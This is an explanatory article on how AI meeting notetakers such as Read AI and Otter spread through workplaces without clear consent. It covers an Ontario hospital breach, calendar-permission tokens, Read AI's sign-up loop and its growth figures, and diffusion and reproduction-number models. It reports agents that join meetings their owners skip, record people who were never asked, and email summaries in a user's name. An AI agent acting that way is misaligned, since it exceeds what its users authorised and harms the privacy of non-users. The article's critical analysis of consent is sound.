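# How AI agents spread through organizations without clear consent

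## Who is asked when an AI agent enters a workplace

An AI notetaker is software that records, transcribes and summarizes a meeting. Some notetakers appear in the call as an extra participant, and others run unseen on one person's device. Universities and hospitals have found them in meetings that nobody meant to record. Their presence can usually be traced to a single agreement by one person.

Suppose a worker named Maria wants notes from a single call, so she tries an AI notetaker. She signs in with her work account, clicks through a screen about her calendar, gets her notes and forgets about the tool. The next week it joins four of her meetings, including one she skips. After each meeting, it emails everyone on the invitation a short summary with a link to the full version, which leads to a sign-up page. Two colleagues sign up to see what they promised to do, according to the notes, and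 the following week the notetaker joins their meetings too.

Maria is invented, but San José State University (SJSU) describes the same sequence to its staff in *Third-party AI “Assistants” in Zoom*, naming Otter and Read AI as examples. Somebody signs up, and the service uses that person's calendar to join a meeting. The other participants then get a notice about a transcript. To read it they need an account, and the service then starts doing the same thing in their meetings. The university's IT staff write that "It doesn't really matter who" signed up first, only that somebody invited that person to a meeting.

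*Agent* here means software that acts on a standing instruction without a fresh request each time. Maria gave one instruction and the software kept acting on it. The word covers notetakers, as well as coding assistants that follow a saved setting whenever they work on a project. Researchers often use a stricter definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 products and included only those that could pursue a broad goal, make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer and adapt to varied tasks. It excluded single-purpose products, so a program that only attends meetings would not qualify. Journalists use the word more loosely. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), calls notetakers agents without further comment. The loose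 sense is the useful one for questions of consent, because a simple program that joins a meeting uninvited raises the same problem as a sophisticated one. The Index is also relevant here because it found that most of the 30 products do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI.

### Four parties, five agreements

Four parties have some claim to a say. The *account holder* signed up for the product. The *host* runs the meeting and can admit or remove participants. The *administrator* controls the organization's software and accounts. *Non-users* never signed up for the product, but it handles their words or contact details.

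All four appear in a case from an Ontario hospital. On September 23, 2024, a group of its physicians met online to discuss liver patients, and Otter's notetaker joined and recorded them without notice. The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), his personal email address was still on the meeting invitation because he had used it against hospital policy and the organizer never removed it. He installed Otter in September 2024, and it found the meeting link in his personal calendar. The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that he did not attend the meeting. The hospital discovered the recording because the tool automatically emailed a summary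 and access to the transcript to a list of 65 people.

The physician had signed up for an Otter account and given it access to his calendar. The organizer had invited a colleague and had no reason to expect a recorder to join too. The hospital's administrators had never approved Otter and had no control over a personal calendar. Nobody asked the doctors on the call, or the seven patients whose names, diagnoses and treatment details were in the transcript, though they were not in the meeting.

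The hospital also relied on the account holder to get the recording deleted. It told him to ask Otter to delete it, and he did not respond. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario replied that the hospital should have asked Otter directly. Its analyst also recommended a compulsory "lobby", in which the host manually approves each participant, for every online meeting where patients are discussed.

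What people call "consent" to a notetaker is really up to five separate agreements.

| Agreement to | What it permits | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|
| An account | The company keeps a login and profile for one person | That person |
| Calendar access | The software reads meeting times, links and guest lists | The account holder, sometimes only with the administrator's approval |
| Recording | The software captures what people say | The people speaking; the host can also refuse it entry |
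| Reuse of the data | The company uses recordings or transcripts for its own ends, such as training AI models | The people whose words they are, and the organization if the matter is confidential |
| Messages to others | The product emails people from the account holder's meetings | The account holder for the sending, the recipients for being on the list |

A person can agree to one use of an AI tool without agreeing to the next. Maria might want an account only to transcribe her own voice memos. She might let software read her calendar for reminders but never want it in her meetings. A host who admits a notetaker to a meeting hasn't thereby agreed to what the company may do with the recording afterwards. Some companies resell data from their notetaking tools or train AI models on confidential transcripts, according to the ABC News report. In Ontario, as Scassa points out, a hospital may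 not share patients' health information with outside companies for such training unless the patients expressly consent, and a physician can't give that consent for them by clicking a button. Even people who are happy to be recorded may not want the summary sent to everyone who was ever on the invitation.

The host has power only over notetakers that show up as participants. When someone runs a notetaker on a separate device, the others in the meeting may have no way of knowing. Much of the protection non-users now have therefore depends on whether users choose to ask them. Thorin Klosowski, a privacy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the Associated Press that asking everyone before a sensitive meeting would be the most polite approach.

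### How a sign-in works, and what a calendar permission adds

Single sign-on lets a worker log in to many products with one account, typically the employer's Google or Microsoft account. The product redirects the worker to Google or Microsoft to log in, and that company then confirms the worker's identity to the product. Google's version gives the product the worker's name, email address and profile picture.

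Calendar access is a separate grant, even if the product requests it moments later in the same series of screens. The product asks for a particular permission, such as reading calendar events, and the worker sees the request and allows it. Google then issues the product two digital keys, called tokens. The access token opens the calendar but soon expires, and the refresh token lets the product get a new one each time. From then on, the product connects directly to Google's servers, without anyone needing to be present.

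A token for Google Calendar does not give access to Google Contacts, but a calendar entry includes the guest list and often the link to the call. A notetaker can therefore find the meeting and the addresses of everyone invited without asking for access to an address book. Microsoft likewise limits software acting for a user to what that user could personally see. This limit is sensible but does little for colleagues, because the user can see the invitations they sent. Microsoft tells administrators that "users are in control of their data", but that principle fits a work calendar badly when other people wrote much of it.

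Google advises developers to request a permission when a user does something that needs it, such as pressing an "Add to Calendar" button. An AI notetaker that followed this advice would request calendar access when a user first told it to attend a scheduled meeting, rather than at sign-up.

Maria was interested in the notetaker for an afternoon, but its permission lasts much longer. Once a user consents, Microsoft records the consent and usually does not ask again. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days in most cases, but the company issues a new one each time the software uses the old one. Google's stop working after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). Because both limits depend on the software's activity rather than the person's, a notetaker that checks a calendar every morning keeps its access indefinitely, even if nobody opens its notes.

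Changing a password may not cut off an app's access to an account, though many people would expect it to. When a user changes a password, Microsoft does not revoke the tokens that apps store on their own servers. Nylas, in *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, reports the same for Google accounts when the user has shared only their calendar.

Revoking permission works if the worker knows what to revoke. Google warns that ending "Sign in with Google" stops the automatic sign-in but leaves the outside service in place. Removing the service's calendar access stops further reading, but according to Google, the company keeps what it has already copied, and the user may have to write to ask for its deletion. When SJSU wrote its advice, Zoom offered no way to cut the connection, so users had to delete their account on the notetaker's own site. In *Read AI*, UC Davis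 tells account holders to open the product's calendar settings and turn off *auto-join*, which makes a notetaker enter every meeting on a connected calendar. It tells people who never made an account to look for a browser extension.

### What the administrator can stop

Administrators have had limited ways to intervene. SJSU could not block notetakers across its Zoom meetings because the bots joined as ordinary callers rather than through the channel Zoom provides for apps. The IT staff instead used waiting rooms and required a university login.

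The calendar is a better place to intervene. In late 2025 Microsoft changed its default so that outside apps would need an administrator's approval to access mail, calendar and Teams data, as it announced in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025). Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* now lists the calendar permissions among those that employees cannot grant alone under the default policy. The change immediately affected some ordinary tools. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* shows new users unable to add Doodle, a scheduling service. Google leaves more to the employee. As it explains in *How authorized access works*, workers can install apps with their work accounts, and administrators can see and revoke those grants afterwards.

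Microsoft's change is an improvement, but it leaves large gaps. It doesn't affect organizations that set their own policy. Microsoft says anyone who had already connected an app can keep using it, so a notetaker connected in the summer of 2025 keeps its access. A personal calendar like the Ontario physician's falls outside the employer's policy. The administrator, one of the four parties, is now asked, but the people in the meeting are no better off. The change can even mean that fewer people are asked, because once an administrator approves a product for the whole organization, Microsoft stops prompting individual workers about it.

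### How products grow through their users

Software companies have a commercial reason to go to Maria first. *Product-led growth* is a business strategy in which the product itself, not salespeople or advertising, brings in new customers. Blake Bartlett of the investment firm OpenView coined the term in 2016. According to OpenView's *What Is Product-Led Growth (PLG)?*, software companies sold to senior IT leaders in the 1980s and 1990s and later to heads of department, but now anyone in an organization can adopt a tool for themselves and their team. Bartlett had noticed that the companies growing this way cared more about the end user than about the executive who signs the contract, according to OpenView's *Inventing Product-Led Growth* (2022). OpenView, which invests in such companies, calls the change a democratization of buying power, but it also lets a product spread inside an organization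 before the administrator has heard of it.

A *viral loop* is a cycle in which one person's ordinary use of a product exposes others to it, and some of them become users who do the same. OpenView's example is the scheduling service Calendly, where every invitation also advertises the product. This is not underhand, because the sender chooses the recipient and deliberately sends the invitation, and the recipient can see what has arrived.

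Other terms describe more forceful designs. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), a study of car systems, credits Brignull with popularizing the term, along with "roach motel", a service that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Researchers now classify the roach motel as *obstruction*, which makes leaving, refusing or removing something harder than joining. The classification by Gray and colleagues reproduced in *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, also includes *forced registration*, which means pressuring or tricking people into signing up unnecessarily. Whether notetakers do this is debatable, because it depends on whether the sign-up is necessary. An email could contain the whole summary, so a company that requires an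 account to read it should have a reason.

*Default-on* means active unless someone finds the setting and turns it off. Many default-on features, such as spell-checkers, are harmless. They become a problem when a company has reason to expect that many people would refuse if asked. Experiments have measured how far defaults and obstruction shift choices. But these terms all concern someone looking at a screen. A non-user in a recorded meeting may have no box to untick and no misleading button to press, so a product with a fair sign-up page could still record people who never saw that page.

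In ordinary word of mouth, Maria might tell a colleague over lunch that the notes are good. She chooses to speak, and the colleague can ignore her. A share button makes this easier, but she still chooses to use it. In her office, however, the software spread through emails she did not choose to send, and her colleagues learned of the recording only when they received the result. If the software had to ask Maria before each meeting and each email, and ask everyone in the room before recording, some of the growth would survive because some people do want the notes. The rest depended on nobody asking. A company's sign-up total includes both kinds of growth, and even a colleague who signs up gladly has agreed only to an account, after the recording took place.

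This may sound too strict for office life, where people take notes without permission and forward minutes to whoever missed the meeting. Those habits are a good reason not to treat every unrequested summary as an abuse. But others in the room can see a person taking notes by hand, and that person stops when they lose interest, whereas the Ontario physician's AI notetaker attended a meeting fifteen months after he had left the hospital.

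## Read AI: meeting summaries that bring in new accounts

Read AI makes an AI notetaker that works in Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet. After a meeting, it produces a report with a summary, action items and a transcript, and anyone can get five reports a month for free. The notetaker's growth is unusually well documented because people with opposite interests have described it. University IT staff wrote about it because they wanted to get rid of it, while the company's chief executive, David Shim, explained to other founders how it grew with almost no advertising. Their accounts broadly agree on how it spread but differ on how far people chose it.

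### How a report becomes an account

Delaney (2024), chief information officer at the University of Memphis, told staff and students in *Read AI Termination for University Users* that Read AI had come into use there "in recent weeks". Delaney described the loop in Teams much as SJSU describes it in Zoom. The university banned Read AI from its accounts and devices and told people to delete the emails.

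UT Dallas, in *Read.ai Removal*, describes the same sequence in more detail. After one employee's notetaker attends a Teams meeting, Read AI emails everyone who was there. UT Dallas calls these marketing emails, though they also offer something the reader may well want. They are *recruiting messages*, meaning messages a product sends to non-users that also invite them to sign up. If an attendee follows the link to the report, Read AI tries to create a fully active trial account through single sign-on, usually with the attendee's Microsoft work login. The new account then tries to join all of the attendee's future Teams meetings and calendar events, whether or not they attend or know that Read AI is on. Each of those meetings can produce another round of emails.

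Read AI says it does nothing "without permission from the account owner". But it tells people who don't remember signing up that they most likely did so to see someone else's meeting report, and that they may have connected their calendar at the same time. The company says the sign-up is short and some people finish it "without remembering they did". It also says that people who rushed through the settings may have chosen an option they would have rejected had they read carefully. The company is describing the same events as the university, and it treats a hurried click as permission.

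Read AI creates an account before it opens the set-up wizard. For people who signed up with Microsoft and have already given calendar access, the wizard shows the Outlook calendar as connected. Someone could therefore have an account and a connected calendar before choosing which meetings the notetaker should attend. UT Dallas reports that the notetaker starts trying to join meetings once account creation has begun. The university's instructions for leaving Read AI begin with finishing the set-up, which suggests that some of its users had never finished it.

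The default settings also help Read AI spread. In its guide to the sign-up process as of the second quarter of 2026, Read AI recommends that users connect their busiest calendar. By default, the notetaker joins every meeting on that calendar, which the company says helps people make the most of a seven-day trial. Users can instead choose to have it join only the meetings they add it to. Read AI emails reports by default to "People with access", which the account holder defines separately for colleagues and outsiders. If the account holder gives either group automatic access, Read AI shares the report with everyone in that group who was on the calendar invitation, whether or not they attended.

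A post on Zoom's community forum, *My Zoom read.ai self-started in someone else's Google Meet* (2025), reports that Read AI appeared in a homeowners' association's Google Meet calls after a user had allowed it in Zoom some time earlier. It showed the user as present at two meetings the user had missed. After the second, it emailed everyone a summary in the user's name, so the neighbors who got it had reason to think the user had sent it. This is a single complaint, but it is consistent with Read AI's *Why is Read still joining my meetings*, which explains that on most platforms a user only has to be on the invitation for the notetaker to attend.

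### What people can read without signing up

Shim described the emails differently in a 2025 podcast interview with Omer Khan. The companies behind older notetakers, he said, told people "you have to come to our website" to see a report because they wanted everyone to buy a subscription. He said Read AI made its notes easy to distribute so that everyone on a call could see their value. But Delaney had described a compulsory account a year earlier, and Read AI still keeps reports behind a login by default.

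The most likely explanation is that the email contains part of the notes and the website has the rest. Chemeketa Community College, writing about free notetakers in general, describes an emailed excerpt with an invitation to view the full notes online, which usually requires an account. Delaney also distinguished the emailed summaries from the full notes. If so, Shim was right about the excerpt but didn't mention having to sign in for the rest. Even that reading is generous to Shim, because according to Read AI's article for puzzled account holders, non-users are invited to sign up to see the summary itself.

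Shim told Khan that some people had objected that recipients might not want the notes. He answered that "everyone was on the call" and could have taken their own. That is a fair defense of sharing a meeting's content with people who attended. It is a weaker defense of sending reports to invitees who were absent, and it doesn't address whether anyone wanted an account.

Read AI says it requires a login for security, so that only the intended participants can see a report. The concern is serious, since an open link would have made the Ontario hospital's breach worse. But checking someone's identity does not require access to their calendar. Read AI already emails a six-digit code to people who sign up with a password, to confirm their address, and a similar code could open one report and do nothing more. Instead, the company takes newcomers through its full set-up before showing them the report.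 It says calendar permission is a required part of that process, although its 2026 guide mentions a banner for users who have not connected a calendar, so some people evidently finish without granting it. The account holder can also let anyone with the link read a report, but the recipient cannot choose that setting.

### Getting out

Leaving Read AI takes more work than joining. The steps below come from UT Dallas's instructions, except the last, which comes from *Feinberg How to Remove Read AI*, Northwestern University's guide for its medical school.

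1. Log in at Read AI's website with the work address, usually through Microsoft. Anyone who cannot log in should ask IT for help and not press "Create account".
2. Finish setting up the account. Along the way, limit the notetaker to events it is invited to, set emailed recaps to "No One" and decline any further connections.
3. Expand the list of reports to 12 months and delete them all, including those that other people shared.
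4. Open the account settings, delete the account and select a reason for leaving.
5. Open Microsoft's list of connected apps and remove Read Meeting Navigator, along with anything else from Read AI.

Some of this is extra caution on the universities' part. Read AI deletes a user's data along with the account, and users can delete the account with one button in the settings. The larger difficulty is that people may not know they have an account, or may look for it in the wrong place. Chapman University's *Being Stalked by Read AI* (2025) warns that removing the Zoom app does not stop the notetaker from joining meetings. Read AI says that some people have accidentally created a second account, which stays active after they close the first. Even after someone deletes their account, Read AI will still join meetings they share with a colleague who uses it.

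The employer cannot close the account either. Read AI refuses to delete accounts at the request of corporate IT departments, and its support staff won't do it for a user, because the company wants to be sure that the owner is the one asking. This protects people from having their notes wiped by someone else, but an organization waiting for a former colleague to reply, as the Ontario hospital was, would be unable to delete the account itself. Read AI offers a form for requesting the deletion of another user's report, but on the same page it tells IT departments that it cannot delete reports for third parties.

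Administrators have more success when they control access through the organization's login. Caltech's *Remove Read AI* explains that the notetaker may still turn up after a block because the user granted permissions beforehand. According to the University of Oxford's *Are your online meetings safe from third party AI bots?*, from August 4, 2025, the university would stop people from signing up to AI transcription bots with their university login and revoke the calendar permissions they had already given. This approach doesn't depend on Read AI's cooperation or on users remembering what they clicked, but it doesn't cover accounts opened with a personal address.

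### What the growth figures count

In September 2025 Shim told Andrew Warner, in *Read.ai is adding 50k users per day*, that people were creating about 50,000 accounts "every single day", or more than a million a month and 12 million a year. Adding 50,000 accounts every day would total about 18 million a year, so his figures fit better if he meant working days. He told Khan that the company had spent almost nothing on marketing, apart from occasional tests costing $5,000 or $10,000.

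These figures come from the company and are for accounts, not people. Shim has given several reasons why the two differ. Students in Colombia created multiple accounts to record their classes, and the company let them. He told Khan that users in some poorer countries cancel and then open another account the next month. The figures also include people who signed up to read one set of notes and people who opened a second account by accident. In early 2026 Shim referred to "5M+" existing users. At a million new accounts a month, the company would add that many accounts in five months. "5M+" may be a loose minimum, but it suggests that the company has far fewer users than sign-ups.

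Read AI's tiny advertising budget shows that it did not buy its growth through ads, but not how much of that growth came from emailed reports. Shim also credited Zoom's app store, which put an early version in front of millions of people, and the publicity that Microsoft and Google gave to AI assistants. The Colombian students seem to have wanted the product, since they brought it to class themselves and shared the recordings with other students. To separate these causes, an outsider would need to know how many non-users receive a report, how many sign up because of it and how many of those then send reports of their own. Shim gave neither interviewer these numbers, so the interviews are not enough to calculate Read AI's reproduction number, the average number of new spreading users that each spreading user produces.

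His retention figure is weak evidence against the charge that people sign up by mistake, because it covers only people who have used Read AI in a meeting. He told Warner that 80% of them stay for at least 30 days, and gave Khan a figure of 81%. With Warner, he also limited the claim to people who had received the reports. Suppose 100 people sign up to see a colleague's notes, and 40 of them later use Read AI in a meeting. If 32 of those 40 are still using it a month later, retention is 80%, even though 68 of the original 100 have stopped using it or never used it in a meeting.

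Shim also did not say what counts as using the product. He spoke of people "actually using the product" after a set number of days, which could mean opening a report or only having the notetaker attend a meeting. Because auto-join is on by default, the second measure would include people who had forgotten about the notetaker. Retention was about 5% when Read AI was a free panel beside the Zoom window that showed live scores for audience engagement. Shim attributes the rise to written summaries, video highlights and better action items. He is probably right in part, since a summary is more useful than an engagement score. But auto-join may also have raised retention, because people no longer had to choose to open a panel. Read AI could settle the matter by publishing how many users open a report each month, or how long people stay after turning auto-join off.

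Revenue is better evidence that people want the product, because a free trial doesn't require a saved payment method. Shim told Khan that annual revenue was in eight figures and that plans cost roughly $15 to $40 per user per month. At those prices, the company would have about 20,000 to 550,000 paying users. That is a substantial number, but a small fraction of the 12 million new accounts a year.

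Nudge Security's *Shadow AI is taking notes* (2026) reports that one of the company's corporate customers found 800 new accounts with an unapproved notetaker in 90 days, nearly double the number from the previous several years. Nudge Security attributes this partly to a requirement that employees sign up and grant calendar access before they could see a colleague's recording. It doesn't name the notetaker, which may not have been Read AI, and it sells software for finding and controlling such accounts, so it benefits from making the problem look large. The customer sorted the accounts into heavy users, accounts idle for six months, and new users who "may have signed up unknowingly". Nudge Security doesn't give the size of each group, so readers can't judge how much of the growth was accidental.

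### When the IT department gets in touch

Shim told Khan that Read AI had no salespeople for its first three years. One employee would open an account, then others would, and eventually the IT department would write to ask what the product was and how to control it. The company replied with a link to a self-service page, often without holding a call. Customers with more than about 100 licenses got an automatic discount there. Shim said that by the time IT wrote, employees were demanding the product from their IT departments.

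People at some companies clearly chose to use Read AI deliberately. Shim described one large technology company with more than a thousand licenses, where 200 product managers pool their customer interviews so that colleagues in other countries can search them. He compared Read AI's path to ChatGPT's, which employers blocked and then accepted because employees kept using it. But a worker who tries ChatGPT alone does not bring it into a colleague's meetings, so ChatGPT's popularity is better evidence of individual choice than Read AI's.

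An administrator who wants Read AI's help in stopping the sign-ups has to become a customer, even if they didn't get in touch to buy anything. Read AI's paid plans include central management of accounts, but only the Enterprise+ plan lets a company block new accounts on its email domain. Read AI describes this feature as a way to prevent free accounts from appearing "in the wild". Memphis and Oxford used their own controls instead, but a small organization without much IT staff may find it easier to pay.

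### Read AI's reply, and what Zoom changed

Read AI says its notetaker never joins a meeting unless an account holder has added it or has a setting that makes it join. It usually asks for admission and then appears as a participant, which the host can remove like any other. Where the platform allows, it posts a message saying that it is recording and naming whoever invited it. Any participant can then type "Opt out" to make the notetaker leave and delete everything it has captured, without approval from the host or the person who brought it. Typing "Read stop" also ends the recording but keeps a report of what came before. If the message contains an opt-out link, people have to click it because the typed command won't work, according to Read AI's *How to Turn Off Read.ai*.

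The opt-out is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge, because one non-user can erase the notes for everyone. Nobody can do that to a colleague's handwritten notes. Opting out also prevents the report, and therefore the emails that might bring in new accounts. But it works only once the recording has begun, and a person has to object in front of colleagues who may want the notes, so a junior employee might reasonably keep quiet. People who arrive late may never see the message. The account holder can also rename the notetaker, for example to "Maria's Notetaker".

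People in a meeting have less protection when the notetaker does not join as a participant. Read AI's desktop and mobile apps record on the user's device and post nothing in the chat. The company tells users to get everyone's consent first, and advises anyone who suspects they are being recorded to ask. In Google Meet, Read AI can also record without appearing as a participant, after someone in the meeting confirms that everybody has agreed. If nobody confirms within five minutes, it asks to join as an ordinary participant instead.

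Read AI can also warn people by email before a meeting, and if anyone opts out then, it records nothing. This comes closest to asking non-users properly. However, only invitees from outside the account holder's workspace get the email, and only if that workspace is on a paid plan and has turned the feature on. UT Dallas staff who followed a report link got trial accounts, which, like free accounts, don't have the feature.

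The company's reply on data is more straightforward. It does not train its models on a customer's meetings unless the customer ticks a box to allow it, and it says it does not sell the information. Of the five agreements that people confuse with consent to a notetaker, this policy addresses the reuse of data but not recording or messages to others. It also shows that Read AI can make a feature opt-in. The company could do the same with auto-join, though it would grow more slowly.

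Zoom made the clearest recent change to the loop. It had no way to block these notetakers when SJSU wrote its advice, but it now requires a signed-in Zoom user to authorize every meeting bot, according to Read AI's *Upcoming Changes to Zoom Meetings*. Read AI can join a Zoom call only if the account holder has connected a Zoom account and is in the meeting under that account. A forgotten notetaker can therefore no longer attend without its owner, and someone who signed up to read one report must also connect Zoom before Read AI can join their Zoom calls.

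Hosts also lose some control over who joins their meetings. Read AI tells users that connecting Zoom makes the notetaker less likely to need the host's admission and lets it into meetings restricted to authenticated users. Host admission and authentication are close to the two defenses that SJSU relied on. Zoom's rule does not cover Teams, where Memphis and UT Dallas saw the product spread, or Google Meet.

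## How built-in sharing multiplies users: a model and a field experiment

Read AI has not published the numbers needed to work out how much of its growth came from emailed reports. Mathematical models can show how much such emails could matter, and why a small change in a product's settings can determine whether it stays with a few people or spreads through a whole organization. A randomized trial on Facebook also measured what automatic messages add to ordinary word of mouth.

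### Two sources of adoption

Frank Bass published the standard model of how new products spread in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven household goods. He tied the timing of a person's first purchase to the number of people who had already bought. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, write the model as:

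f(t) = [p + qF(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which people are adopting. The second bracket is the share who have yet to adopt. The first bracket is the rate at which those people adopt, and it has two parts. The coefficient p measures outside influence, which does not depend on how many others have adopted, and q measures imitation, whose effect grows as more people adopt.

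*The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. At launch there is nobody to imitate, so people adopt at a rate of 0.1. Once half of the eventual buyers have the product, the rate for the rest is 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.3. Over the product's life, imitation accounts for about 60% of adoptions.

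In an office, an employer's encouragement is an outside influence. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and found that employers' investments in AI chatbots increased workers' use of them. Maria's colleagues signed up after her notetaker emailed them, which counts as imitation. Van den Bulte and Joshi point out that both influences act on everyone who has not yet adopted, so the two coefficients do not describe separate groups of people, although writers often speak of "innovators" and "imitators". For example, a colleague who opens Maria's summary may also have seen the product in Zoom's app store.

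The Bass model is of limited use for questions of consent, because q includes every influence that grows with the number of users. It includes both Maria's recommendation over lunch and an email that her notetaker sends without asking her, and the sales curve doesn't separate the two. Van den Bulte and Joshi warn that it is hard to identify causes from such totals, so even a complete record of Read AI's daily sign-ups would not show how many began with an emailed report.

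The Bass model also assumes that everyone in the target group eventually adopts, so weaker imitation only delays adoption, and that adopters never stop influencing others. Neither assumption suits a product that might stop spreading early, or one whose spread depends on how long people leave it connected to their calendars. Epidemiologists have a model that allows for both possibilities.

### When a product can spread by itself

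For a new disease, the reproduction number is the contact rate multiplied by the chance of transmission per contact and the length of the infectious period, as *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* sets out. The equivalent for a notetaker is:

R = non-users reached per week × share who become spreading users × weeks an account stays connected

A spreading user is someone whose account exposes other people to the product. Someone who signs up to read one report, and whose notetaker never attends a meeting, adds to the company's account total but not to R. If R is above 1, each spreading user brings in more than one new spreading user on average, and the product can keep growing without advertising. If R is below 1, each round of recruits is smaller than the last.

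Here is an invented example. In Maria's company, each connected notetaker reaches six new non-users a week, 2% of them become spreading users, and an account stays connected for ten weeks. R is therefore 6 × 0.02 × 10 = 1.2. The share of the company that eventually ends up on the product, z, comes from the final-size equation:

1 − z = exp(−Rz)

The left side is the share of people who never become users, and the right side is the chance that any one person never does. If a share z of the company become users who spread the tool, and each would recruit R people picked at random, then each person receives an average of Rz successful attempts. If these attempts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). The two sides must be equal, which is why *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) describes the equation as a consistency condition. With R = 1.2, they are equal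 when z is about 0.31, so the notetaker reaches about 31% of the company.

The table shows what happens when one or two of the invented numbers change.

| Case | Reached per week | Share who become spreading users | Weeks connected | R | Final share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 2% | 10 | 1.2 | 31% |
| Account stays connected longer | 6 | 2% | 26 | 3.12 | 95% |
| Half as many people reached | 3 | 2% | 10 | 0.6 | Dies out |
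| Half as many reached, longer connection | 3 | 2% | 26 | 1.56 | 62% |
| Access expires after eight weeks | 6 | 2% | 8 | 0.96 | Dies out |

The results change most sharply around R = 1. Shortening the connection from ten weeks to eight lowers R by a fifth, which is enough to stop the spread. When R is 0.6, Maria's account leads on average to 1.5 others before the chain ends.

Even with R above 1, the product may not take off, because a single early user may recruit nobody. The final-size equation describes only outbreaks that take off, as *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) makes explicit. If the number of recruits per user varies only by chance (following a Poisson distribution), a product with R = 1.2 that starts with Maria alone dies out about 69% of the time. If five people start independently, all five chains die out only about 15% of the time. A large company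 that sees one notetaker die out therefore can't assume that the next one will too.

Each part of the formula corresponds to a design choice. Sending reports to everyone on the invitation by default increases the number of people reached. Auto-join does too, because the notetaker attends more meetings. Requiring an account to read the report can increase the share of people who become spreading users. Making it hard to leave keeps accounts connected longer, because people who want to leave take longer or give up. This can also undo the benefit of sharing reports with fewer people. In the table, halving the number of people reached stops the spread if accounts last ten weeks, but if they last 26 weeks, the notetaker still reaches 62% of the company.

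A good product can spread just as far by honest means. Suppose users of another tool recommend it to only two colleagues a week, but 6% of those colleagues become spreading users, and people keep it for ten weeks because they like it. R is again 1.2, and the tool also spreads to 31% of the company. R measures only how well a product spreads, so a high value doesn't indicate whether people agreed to it.

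### What automatic messages added on Facebook

To measure how much a sharing feature contributes, Aral and Walker (2011), in *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design*, randomly gave users different versions of the same product. Comparing people whose friends use a product with people whose friends don't would not have been enough, because friends tend to have similar tastes and might have found the product separately.

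The product was a free Facebook app for sharing opinions about films, actors and directors. Over 44 days, Aral and Walker recruited 9,687 users through advertisements and tracked how many of their 1.4 million friends installed the app. The researchers tested two features. *Notifications* went out automatically when a user did something ordinary in the app, such as naming a favorite film, and Facebook showed them to a random selection of the user's friends. *Invitations* went only to friends the user picked, with an optional personal message.

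Aral and Walker assigned 405 users to a control version with neither feature, 4,600 to a version with notifications only, and 4,682 to a version with both. The app's developer insisted on the small control group, fearing that too many users without the features would stunt the app's growth.

Friends of people with notifications adopted the app at a rate 246% higher than friends of the control group. For friends of people with both notifications and invitations, the rate was 344% higher. The "additional 98%" for invitations in the paper's abstract is the difference between these figures, so it is a percentage of the control group's rate. Compared with notifications alone, having both features raised the rate by about 28%.

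An invitation was much more likely than a notification to lead to an installation. Of 160 invitations, 16 led directly to an installation, or 10%. Of 69,980 notifications, 666 did, or about 1%. Invitations had a smaller advantage in Aral and Walker's statistical model, where one more invitation raised the rate of adoption among a user's friends by 6% and one more notification raised it by 2%. Notifications still produced nearly all the installations that came directly from messages, because there were more than 400 times as many of them.

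The number of invitations is the result most relevant to consent. The 4,682 people who could send them sent 160, about one for every 29 users. For each person who had notifications, the app automatically sent between seven and eight. Most of the app's recruiting therefore came from messages that nobody specifically chose to send. The trial does not show what would happen if Maria had to approve each email from her notetaker. Approving a ready-made summary takes less effort than choosing a friend and writing to them, so more people would probably do it.

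The 16 installations from invitations are also too few to explain the whole benefit of having both features. Users with both had an average of 0.10 friends who adopted the app, against 0.07 for users with notifications only, a difference of well over 100 adoptions across the group. Aral and Walker found that people with both features used the app more, which sent out more notifications, and that people used it more when more of their friends had joined. Having both features was also associated with lasting use, while the extra use among people with notifications only faded. Since no group had invitations alone, the trial can't show what personal invitations would achieve without notifications.

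The headline percentages are less precise than they look. Control users had an average of 0.01 friends who adopted, or about six adopters at most in the whole group. The standard error that Aral and Walker report implies that notifications multiplied the adoption rate by between about 1.8 and 6.8. The evidence that notifications increased adoption is good, but 246% is only the middle of that wide range.

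The app also did not spread by itself. The 9,687 recruited users led to 992 adoptions among their friends, or about 0.1 each. Some users joined late in the trial and had less time to recruit anyone, but the figure needed to be about ten times higher to reach 1. The features multiplied a very small number, and the app still depended on advertisements that cost 62 cents for each recruited user. The same increase could make a product spread by itself if people recommended it more often. If word of mouth alone gave a notetaker an R of 0.4, the notetaker would die out. If automatic messages multiplied that by 3.46, as notifications did on Facebook, R would be about 1.4 and the notetaker would reach half the company.

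The multiple may be different for notetakers. A meeting summary may contain a task for the recipient, which is a stronger reason to click than news of a friend's favorite film. But a work account may have an administrator who can block the sign-up, and people may have grown tired of automatic messages since 2011. Aral and Walker also did not measure whether friends welcomed the notifications. They acknowledged that bombarding people with messages could have social downsides, but left that question to later research.

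### How offices differ from the model

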